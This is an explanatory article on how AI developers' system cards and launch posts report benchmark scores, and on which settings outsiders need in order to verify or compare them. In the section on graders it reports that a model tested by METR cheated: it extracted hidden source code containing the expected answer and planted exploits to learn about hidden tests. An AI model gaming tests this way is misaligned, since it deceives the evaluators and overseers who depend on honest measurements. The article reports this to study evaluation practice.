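# How AI system cards report benchmark scores, and what outsiders can verify

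## System cards and the benchmark scores they report

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model, the tests it ran on the model's abilities and safety, and its reasons for release. OpenAI describes the card for its GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work on safety risks before deployment. Anthropic similarly introduces its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 as a set of pre-deployment evaluations.

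Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has 245 pages, on topics including biological weapons, hacking, the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) and its possible welfare. About fifteen of those pages cover ordinary capability benchmarks, which readers use to rank models.

The term "model card" is older than "system card". In principle, a model card describes only a model, while a system card also covers the safeguards and products around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) follows this distinction by describing a monitor that blocks dangerous answers and the grounds for suspending a user's account, neither of which is part of the model. In practice, the companies use the two names loosely. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction of "model card" to "system card" on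 one page, but an entry four days later refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card". OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for an image classifier among the system cards for its large models.

Companies also announce a model in a launch post, a web page written to attract users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) contains prices, praise from customers and more than thirty rows of benchmark results, and refers readers to the system card for the details of safety testing. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 4.7 likewise shows charts of results and leaves the full safety evaluations to the card. But Anthropic also put a large table of benchmark scores in the Mythos Preview card, while OpenAI put no such table in the GPT-5.5 card. A reader looking for a particular score therefore has to know which document the company put it in.

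Developers write their own system cards, and most of the benchmark scores in them are first-party results, meaning scores that a developer reports for its own model. A third-party result is one that someone else measured. Outside testers also contribute to the cards, mostly on dangerous capabilities. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills before launch, and OpenAI included the findings in the card.

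Reviewers, journalists and rival developers all use system cards. *GPT-5.5*, a review of the model on the site GreaterWrong, begins with the system card, as its writer does whenever a model has one. Journalists build comparison tables from cards and launch posts, and so do developers. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic took competing models' scores from their developers' own cards or from public leaderboards.

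### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's percentage score on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether it can repair and extend real software, depends on how those tasks were built. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page describes the process. Each task starts with two consecutive versions of the code from a software project's recorded history, where the later version fixes a bug or adds a feature. New tests that came with the change must fail on the old code and pass on the new ("fail-to-pass"), and tests that check whether unrelated functions still work must pass on both ("pass-to-pass"). Engineers rebuild the project's software environment so that the tests run reliably. Human experts then write a problem statement and a list of requirements, with enough context for a solver to reach the same result without being told how.

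The model receives the old code and the written problem, then edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade its patch. A task counts as resolved only if the patch passes every test in both groups. The score, or resolve rate, is the percentage of tasks resolved. The tasks are fairly large, with reference solutions, called gold patches, that change 107 lines across four files on average.

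SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks, but the scores that developers publish are normally for the 731 in its public set, where each task is worth about 0.14 of a percentage point. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale Labs holds back the remaining 858 for later use.

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs other software to open files, run commands and try again. This software, called a harness or, in some sources, a scaffold, includes the prompts, the tools, the handling of memory and the loop that lets the model act. Most current models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they compute before answering. A benchmark score measures the model, harness and settings together. When Scale Labs first ran the benchmark, with a harness called SWE-Agent, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-5 at 23.3%. (The same page gives 23.1%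 a paragraph later.) According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the top score on the same 731 tasks reached 80.3% within eight months. Better models surely account for much of that rise, but the two percentages don't show how much came from better harnesses or longer computation.

### Repeating, comparing and judging a score

People check published scores for different reasons, and a disclosure that satisfies one of them may be useless for another.

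The most modest aim is to repeat a score by running the same model on the same benchmark and getting about the same number. A reader needs details such as the benchmark version, the harness, the reasoning effort, the limits on time and text, and the number of attempts. For example, according to a footnote in Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% on a science benchmark's public leaderboard and 29.0% in Anthropic's own set-up. Anthropic attributes the difference to noise, which is reasonable because the standard error is at least 3.5 points.

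Attempts to reproduce a score can also fail for no apparent reason. While preparing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tried to reproduce the best earlier results of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, on a test of command-line work. Anthropic's tests had matched the reported scores in February, but by April it could no longer reproduce them, and it left the model out of that comparison.

Comparing two models requires more than reproducible scores. Suppose one developer allows its model four hours per task and another allows one hour. Both may report their scores honestly, and an outsider who knew both test setups could reproduce them, but the gap between the scores would partly reflect the difference in time allowed. A matched re-run, which tests both models on the same version of the benchmark with the same harness, limits and scoring, would settle the comparison. Without one, a reader needs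 at least a description of both setups to see where they differ and guess which model the differences favor.

Even a matched re-run does not establish that the score reflects ability. The usual worry is contamination, which means that test problems or their answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, on an older relative of SWE-bench Pro, compares contamination to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam, which helps them even if they don't learn the answers by heart. Memorization is the narrower case in which a model reproduces an answer it saw in training instead of working it out. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the gold patch, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. Testing two contaminated models under identical conditions would therefore still not compare their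 skill.

Scale Labs designed SWE-bench Pro to reduce this risk. It drew the public tasks from projects under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms, in the hope that developers would keep such code out of their training data. The evidence so far suggests they have not. Anthropic reports signs of memorization in SWE-bench Pro and two related benchmarks, although four pages later in the same card it describes SWE-bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage". Datacurve makes a broader objection in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, arguing that tasks taken from public code history come with their published solutions. Datacurve promotes a competing benchmark, but Anthropic's findings support it on this point.

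The private tasks should help here, since models are unlikely to have trained on unpublished code. In Scale Labs' early tests, GPT-5 fell from 23.1% on the public set to 14.9% on the private one, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%, which reversed their order. The private projects are different software and may be harder, so the drops don't measure how much of each public score came from memory. The reversal is more interesting, though GPT-5 led by only 0.4 points on the public set.

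A reader needs a filter analysis to judge how far memorization inflates a score. The developer, or anyone else with the model's answers, removes the problems that show signs of memorization, using one or more thresholds of suspicion, and scores the model again on the rest (the clean subset). Transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did on each problem, would also help because they can show whether the model worked its way to a correct patch or produced it without any apparent work.

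Problems with a benchmark's tasks can make a score misleading even without contamination. In its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had five software engineers review each task that an automated check had flagged. They identified 249 problem tasks, about a third of the public set.

### The comparison of April 2026

The documents published with three models in April are still a good example of how developers report scores, although newer models have since replaced these at the frontier. On 7 April Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners for defensive work because of the model's hacking abilities. On 16 April it put Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded the new model was weaker than Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on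 23 April.

The table gives their results on SWE-bench Pro and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Document that carries both figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 82.7% | OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 69.4% | OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 |
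| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | 82% | Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview |

Taken at face value, the reported scores put Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, or about 42 of 731 tasks, and far behind it on Terminal-Bench. Mythos Preview leads by a wide margin on SWE-bench Pro but trails GPT-5.5 by 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench, which is less than a single task is worth.

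The middle row's figures for an Anthropic model come from an OpenAI document. OpenAI does not seem to have measured the first figure itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gave the same 64.3% when Anthropic launched the model, a week before OpenAI's table appeared, and longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's card, lists it too. Anthropic has also copied from OpenAI, since its card and OpenAI's post give the same 57.7% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. A table comparing several companies' models is often a collection of results that each company measured for its own models, rather than the results of a single evaluation.

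On the day GPT-5.5 launched, the trade magazine Research & Development World compared the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos*, Buntz (2026) found nine benchmarks for which both companies had published figures. He put Mythos Preview ahead on six, called two effectively tied, and gave one to GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses more computation on each answer. He warned that the comparison was imprecise, partly because of two benchmarks in the table. On Terminal-Bench, the companies had used different harnesses, and OpenAI had disclosed no matched re-run. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic had published a filter analysis for Mythos Preview, while OpenAI had marked its row with an asterisk about memorization but published no such analysis.

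Buntz mistakenly credits the Opus 4.7 figures to the GPT-5.5 system card. They are in the launch post, along with GPT-5.5's own scores on both benchmarks. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI published the two documents on the same day, but a reader who opens the card to check the 58.6% will find neither the score nor the asterisk. The card reports no SWE-bench Pro result, and it mentions Terminal-Bench only once, without a number, as part of the evidence that the model lacks the autonomy to cause trouble inside the company.

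His complaint about the missing re-run is sound, though not every re-run was feasible. Anthropic could hardly have tested GPT-5.5 for a card that it published sixteen days before the model came out. OpenAI could not simply buy access to Mythos Preview; even the European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without obtaining it, according to a New York Times report that Buntz cites. But OpenAI could have run its own model under the settings that Anthropic had described. It could also have tested Opus 4.7, which anyone could pay to use from 16 April.

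Like OpenAI, Anthropic left out the filter analysis. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores*, a personal note by ddxgz, quotes a footnote in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 announcement, where the company stated that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems for memorization and that the model's lead over its predecessor held without them. The note criticizes Anthropic for reporting the 64.3% score anyway, and for not disclosing either the flagged problems or the score without them.

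## The test settings a reader needs

According to the last line of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5, the company ran its tests with reasoning effort set to "xhigh" in "a research environment, which may provide slightly different output from production ChatGPT". This covers only OpenAI's own models. The post doesn't give the effort setting behind the scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the neighboring columns. For most rows, it also omits the harness, the limits on time and text, and the number of attempts. Any of these can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

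### The version of the test and of the model

A benchmark can change without changing its name. Maintainers fix broken tasks, drop others or rewrite the scoring script, and scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. OpenAI handles this properly in its row for MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, by noting that the scores come from Scale AI after an April 2026 update.

Scores also depend on which subset of a benchmark is used, as the drop from SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to its private ones showed. The same is true of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, publishes only some of the games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had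 a headline score of 7.8%, presumably on the unpublished games, but scored 13.3% on the public ones. A writer can fairly quote either figure if they name the subset.

Model names are just as imprecise. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published test results and found that one organization reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, while another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organizations may well have tested different ones. In a milder example, two figures in the Claude Opus 4.7 column of OpenAI's table belong to the older Opus 4.6. OpenAI labels them, but anyone who copies the column without the labels will attribute those two scores to the wrong model.

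The same model can be tested in different versions. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it both the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without some of the usual safeguards. A safeguard that makes a model refuse a task lowers its score on that task without making it less capable. A reader therefore needs to know the dated version of the model, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the tester used the public product or an internal version.

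### The harness and the tools

OpenAI examined Sol's attempts at the puzzle games because its staff couldn't explain the low score. It found that much of the problem came from ARC Prize's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

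OpenAI changed both settings. Its version kept the reasoning from one move to the next and used "compaction", which summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The model itself was the same. (OpenAI's version also measured the length limit in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, instead of characters. OpenAI says this made little difference, since most of the text consisted of game grids in which a character is a token.)

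OpenAI sells the programming interface that keeps the reasoning, so it had an interest in this result. But ARC Prize has since found the same pattern with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

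| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

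ARC Prize put the best score from each of two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, at the top of its announcement. The two runs also used different reasoning effort settings, "max" for the 62.7% score and "high" for the 99.9% score. At the same effort setting, switching from the first harness to the second raised the score by 35.9 points at max and 45.1 points at high.

Readers who saw only the 99.9% score got a distorted picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press reported that score next to Sol's 7.8%, although Sol was tested on a different harness, called Standard. On the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

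OpenAI recommends testing with the settings of its own products because, it says, they best match real use. ARC Prize replies that a minimal interface shared by all providers gives a consistent comparison, and that a future general AI ought to manage with it. Someone who plans to buy access to Astra will care more about performance under product settings, while someone ranking models will care more about a consistent comparison. But a shared harness can still be unfair. For example, one that discards reasoning will most disadvantage models trained to rely on it. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them, which seems the right way to resolve the dispute.

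Access to tools can also change a score. OpenAI's post reports results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, both without tools and with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 44.4% to 41.4% without tools, but GPT-5.5 leads by 52.2% to 51.4% with them. Similarly, GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.4 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro without tools and 1.5 points behind it with them. Some of these leads are small, but a reader who saw only one of the two rows would get a different ranking from a reader who saw only the other. The row labels also don't identify which tools the models had, which matters because a web search helps in a different way from a calculator.

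Tools can do part of a task for the model. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra wrote programs to read the game board, search for routes and check its predictions. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no such help.

Other parts of a harness are harder to see. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists the instructions given to the model and the rules for timeouts, retries, and runs that fail because a server crashed. It cites SWE-agent, the harness that Scale Labs later used for its first SWE-bench Pro runs. SWE-agent's developers raised the score by 10.7 percentage points with the same underlying model, GPT-4 Turbo. Different prompts alone can make scores incomparable. For Tau2-bench Telecom, a customer-service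 test, OpenAI used the original prompts and left the other companies' cells blank because those companies had changed the prompts.

### Reasoning effort, limits and repeated attempts

On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting. On the Provider Adapter harness, it varied by only 3.2 points. Readers therefore can't use a fixed correction to compare scores from different effort settings, because the effect of the setting depends on the harness.

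The names of the settings are also a poor guide to how well a model will score or how much a run will cost. With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high at "none" as at "low". The max setting cost the least of the six on both harnesses, presumably because a model that does more reasoning on each move needs fewer moves. And "high" at one company may not mean the same amount of computation as "high" at another. A record should give the label, but the number of tokens used or the cost of the run is more informative.

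Limits determine when the tester stops a model that hasn't finished. A cap on the length of one reply can cut off an answer halfway. A cap on the whole task, in tokens, minutes, moves or dollars, can stop an agent (a model that repeatedly acts and looks at the result) even if it was making progress. A time limit, such as Terminal-Bench sets for each task, also makes the score depend on how fast the company's servers run. Readers need to know both the limit and how the tester scored unfinished work, since one tester might mark it as a failure and another might grade whatever was there.

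The number of attempts can matter even more, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, and the tester lets it try every task four times, with each attempt independent of the others. There are several ways to turn the attempts into a score:

- The average over all attempts is 60%.
- If one success in four is enough (a rule known as pass@4), the expected score is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97.4%.
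- If all four attempts must succeed, it is 0.6⁴, or 13.0%.

A second model that always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 60% under all these rules. The two models get the same score with one attempt per task but different scores with four, so nobody can convert a pass@4 score into a single-attempt score without the results for each task. Real models fall between these extremes.

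Repeated attempts also show how much of a score is luck. NIST AI 800-3, a technical report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applied statistical models called generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases this method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This kind of analysis needs results for individual questions, which a single percentage in a launch post does not provide.

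### The grader

A grader scores what the model did. Multi-step tasks can be scored all-or-nothing or with partial credit. If a model completes four of the five required steps in an office task, it earns nothing under the first rule and 80% under the second. A model that nearly always completes most of the steps could therefore score close to zero or close to the top, depending on the rule. Published results for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, have used both rules.

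Discrepancies between reported scores are hard to explain afterwards. Marie found that Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a figure Google copied, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for the model and Meta reported 50.3%. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark's revision, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, but no one can tell which from the tables alone.

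Some percentages reflect more than the share of tasks solved. ARC-AGI-3, for example, compares the number of actions a model takes with the median among people who completed the same level. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of its games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% under this rule. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that it failed more than a third of the games.

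Cheating is the hardest case for a grader. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

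METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for handling cheating attempts. Its standard method counts them as failures and gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left. All three estimates use the same runs of the same model, yet the largest is about 24 times the smallest.

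METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its standard rule is the most sensible of the three, and I think the only one a reader could use to rank models, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it could solve the task. But the rule may be too harsh on a model that could have solved the task honestly and took an available shortcut. METR also says that prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A useful report of an agent test therefore gives the rule for cheating, the number of runs it affected, and the score under at least one other rule. METR reported the rules and scores here.

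### What proposed standards ask developers to state

Several groups have tried to turn lists like this into a form that developers could fill in. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and presents a short summary card. Developers enter the kinds of input and output tested, the languages tested, and the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each ability, with the same details for safety tests. The card also has space for outside risk assessments and footnotes.

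They tried the card on existing models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they entered "N.A" as the metric for six of eleven benchmark scores and in every safety field. The card suits questions that a model answers in one reply. But its main table has no column for the harness, reasoning effort, limits or number of attempts. These settings matter most for an agent, and they would have to go in the footnotes.

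STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is narrower, covering what developers should report about chemical and biological tests in their model reports. This includes what a test measures, how the developer ran it, and how the result informed decisions about the model. Ordinary benchmark tables don't include the last item. It belongs in STREAM because a developer uses such a test to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, and a reader can't check that judgment from the score alone.

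NIST's guidance is the most official, but it is voluntary and apparently unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, released on 30 January 2026 and open for comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, says the draft asks evaluators to document settings such as reasoning effort and temperature (how random the model's word choices are). The article also mentions an example budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output, which would prevent a model from scoring higher than others merely by using more computation.

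NIST AI 800-2 was a draft in January, and NIST does not seem to have issued a final version since. The center that wrote it has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for automated tests. It left agent tests out of scope and referred readers to other documents, including the NIST draft, for matters such as harness design.

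### How Evaluation Cards counts the gaps

Most proposals of this kind depend on developers filling in a new form, but Reuel and colleagues observe that such forms have not caught on. Their system, Evaluation Cards, instead gathers results that are already public and shows what is missing. It draws on leaderboards, benchmark papers, developers' reports and community contributions, and by June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models.

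To judge whether someone could repeat a test, the system looks for two fields: temperature and max_tokens, the greatest length it allows for the model's output. A result gets a warning if either is absent. In symbols, the warning is

G = 1 − p(temperature) × p(max_tokens)

where p is 1 if the record contains the field and 0 if it doesn't. G is 0 only when both are present. For GPT-5 the system held 213 results, and 202 of them, or 95%, got the warning. Over the whole collection the share was 96.5%.

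Most of this is not OpenAI's fault, because 186 of the 213 results came from third parties and 27 came from OpenAI. But developers look worse in a direct comparison. Reuel and colleagues had both a developer's record and an outsider's record for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

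These numbers describe the database's records, which can omit details that the original publications include. If a developer states the temperature in an appendix and the collection software misses it, the field counts as missing. For agent tests, the system also checks for an evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits, and it found both missing in 100% of cases. I suspect that collection errors explain part of this result, the most extreme of the findings. Developers disclose little about their limits, but a figure of exactly 100% suggests that the software may not have searched the right places.

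The missing settings seem to matter. Three organizations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In 94 of 181 cases where more than one organization had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. The comparison doesn't account for random variation, which may explain some of these differences on small benchmarks. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one organization.

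Temperature and max_tokens are a reasonable minimum for a test with one question and one reply, but for an agent they leave out nearly every setting in this section. Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature at all, and a reader learns little from a limit on one reply when an agent writes hundreds of them. Astra's runs at high effort could have had the same temperature and max_tokens and still scored 54.8% and 99.9%.

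Reuel and colleagues' definition for agent tests is much better because it adds the harness, the plan and the limits, but it leaves out reasoning effort, even though their data format has a place for it. It also wouldn't distinguish METR's three estimates, which all used the same harness and limits. A better minimum for agent tests could leave temperature optional but would include the exact model, the benchmark version and subset, the harness with its version and tools, the reasoning effort, the limits for the whole task, the number of attempts and how they are combined, and the grading rule, including how it treats cheating.

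### A disclosure record for one score

The record below for Astra's 62.7% uses information from ARC Prize's announcement, plus one detail from OpenAI's July post.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score and tester | 62.7%, measured by ARC Prize |
| Benchmark and subset | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private games |
| Model | GPT-6 Astra; no dated version given |
| Harness | Standard; the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep |
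| Tools | None, going by OpenAI's description of the official harness in July |
| Reasoning effort | max |
| Limits | Not given in the announcement |
| Attempts | Not given in the announcement |
| Grader | Action efficiency relative to a human baseline |
| Cost of the run | $26,098 |

ARC Prize says its public code repository and testing policy describe both harnesses, so readers can look there for the remaining settings. A complete record would list those settings itself, in entries as short as "one attempt per game" or "stops after a fixed number of actions".

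The same form would have more blanks for GPT-5.5's 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro. In its post, OpenAI gives the model's name, the public subset, the xhigh setting and the research environment, and says that the model solves tasks "in a single pass". The fields for the harness, its tools and the limits would stay blank. A reader can take the grading rule from the benchmark itself, if OpenAI used it unchanged.

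### Cost, length and trade secrets

Developers can reasonably object to demands for more testing because it is expensive. The twelve runs in ARC Prize's table cost about $358,500 together, and few benchmarks will be run that extensively for every new model. Dhar and colleagues agree that a reporting standard should not require tests that place an undue computational burden on developers. But writing down the settings of a completed test requires no computation, and the developer already had to choose an effort level and a time limit to run it. Someone still has to copy out the settings, so Dhar and colleagues suggest software that drafts the entries from existing technical documents for the developer to check.

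Length is a weaker objection. Most settings will be the same from row to row, so a launch post can state them once and note exceptions beside the rows they affect. Listing ten settings for each of thirty rows would make the post unreadable. OpenAI gives the effort level for its whole post in half a sentence of the closing note. The full record can go in a linked file, or on an extra page of the system card if the card is already as long as a book. Evaluation Cards already presents the same data both as a plain-language summary for officials and other non-specialists and as a detailed view for researchers.

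Reuel and colleagues worry that developers may present a complete form as proof of a good test, when a bad benchmark can also have every field filled in. Their system therefore gives no grades or pass marks, though they concede that some people will still read completeness as quality.

The most serious objection is that disclosure could reveal trade secrets, because a good harness takes work to build and competitors could copy it. Most of the fields don't reveal any. Nobody can copy a model from its benchmark version, effort level or number of attempts, and OpenAI published the two settings that tripled its score once it had a reason to. Prompts and custom tools are harder to disclose. A developer could show these to an outside tester in confidence, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness. METR finds it reasonable for developers to share technical details on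 such terms and to check the resulting report for sensitive information. The public then has to trust the tester instead of reading the settings for itself. A developer that dislikes this arrangement could keep its harness private and publish a second score, from a public harness, next to the first.

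## Matched re-runs of competing models

Even if two developers disclosed every setting behind their scores, readers still wouldn't know how many points each difference in set-up accounts for. A matched re-run removes this guesswork because the tester uses the same benchmark version, harness, limits and number of attempts for both models, and treats refusals and unfinished attempts the same way.

Careful testers also check their set-up by running a model that someone else has already measured. Anthropic did this for the Mythos Preview card when it graded proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. It scored the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 42.3%, while the MathArena project had measured 47.0%. A five-point gap between a score from Anthropic and one from MathArena is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

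A little notation shows what goes wrong without a matched run. Let s(A, 1) be the score of model A in set-up 1. If one company tests model A in set-up 1 and another tests model B in set-up 2, the difference between the published scores is

s(A, 1) − s(B, 2) = [s(A, 1) − s(B, 1)] + [s(B, 1) − s(B, 2)]

The first bracket compares the two models in the same set-up, which is the comparison the reader wants. The second bracket is the effect of the set-up on model B, and nobody can calculate it unless someone has run B in both set-ups.

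### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench

In April, commentators compared the models' scores directly anyway. Daniel Vaughan's *GPT-5.5 Drops* (2026), a post for users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, calls GPT-5.5's 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 a narrow win over Mythos Preview's 82%.

Anthropic reported that it used Terminus-2, a harness from the benchmark's developers, at maximum reasoning effort and with the benchmark's normal time limits. Mythos Preview could use a million tokens per task and 32,000 per reply, and it made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. Because server speed affects the score, Anthropic ran the test through its ordinary commercial service.

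OpenAI's post doesn't include the harness or limits for its Terminal-Bench row. Buntz says the harness was Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding tool. He may well be right, since Anthropic had noted that OpenAI used a specialized harness for GPT-5.4's score.

Anthropic also ran a second test because it thought the time limits in version 2.0 let factors such as server speed obscure real improvements. It applied the corrections the maintainers were preparing for version 2.1 and raised the limits to four hours, about four times the normal allowance. It also ran GPT-5.4 under both sets of conditions, so the published figures come from three set-ups.

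| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0, run by OpenAI | 82.7% | 75.1% | – |
| Version 2.0, normal limits, run by Anthropic | – | 68.3% | 82% |
| 2.1 fixes, four-hour limits, run by Anthropic | – | 75.3% | 92.1% |

No row contains both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's rows aren't fully matched either, because it ran GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI but apparently ran Mythos Preview in Terminus-2 both times.

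### The bridge through GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 appears in all three rows, so it is tempting to use it as a bridge. It scored 75.1% in OpenAI's set-up and 75.3% in Anthropic's more generous one, a gain of 0.2 points. If GPT-5.5 gained the same amount, its score would be

82.7 + (75.3 − 75.1) = 82.9

and Mythos Preview, at 92.1%, would lead by 9.2 points.

This assumes that a change of set-up changes every model's score by the same number of points, but in Anthropic's own measurements, the fixes and extra time raised GPT-5.4's score by 7.0 points and Mythos Preview's by 10.1. The difference is larger relative to each model's original failure rate, which fell by more than half for Mythos Preview, from 18% to 7.9%, and by less than a quarter for GPT-5.4, from 31.7% to 24.7%.

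The 0.2-point change is also misleadingly small, because it is the sum of two large changes that nearly cancelled. GPT-5.4 scored 6.8 points lower when Anthropic ran it than when OpenAI did, on nominally the same version of the benchmark. It then gained 7.0 points from the fixes and longer limits. Anthropic doesn't give the reasoning effort it used for GPT-5.4 alongside these results, and a lower setting could explain part of the 6.8-point drop.

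GPT-5.5's score might change quite differently. If it lost nothing in the move to Anthropic's set-up and then gained 7.0 points, it would reach 89.7%, and Mythos Preview would lead by only 2.4 points. If it instead gained 10.1 points, as Mythos Preview did, it would reach 92.8% and lead by 0.7 points. Readers can't tell from the April figures which of these is closest.

### What later runs on version 2.1 add

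Terminal-Bench's maintainers released version 2.1 on 6 May, correcting 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine tasks relied on outside software that had since changed. Eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. One task, for example, asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for Spark SQL. Among the pairs of model and harness in the maintainers' chart, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gained the most, at 12.1 points.

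The new version changed rankings less than scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on both versions and found a Spearman correlation of 0.958 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation would be the same if twelve of the agents had each moved two places and the rest had not moved. An old score can therefore still separate a strong agent from a weak one, but it is a poor guide to the order of two agents ranked next to each other.

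The official 2.1 leaderboard makes it possible to test the bridging method, because the Terminal-Bench team ran several models both in Terminus 2 and in a harness from the model's own developer. (Claude Fable 5, in the table, is an Anthropic model from June.)

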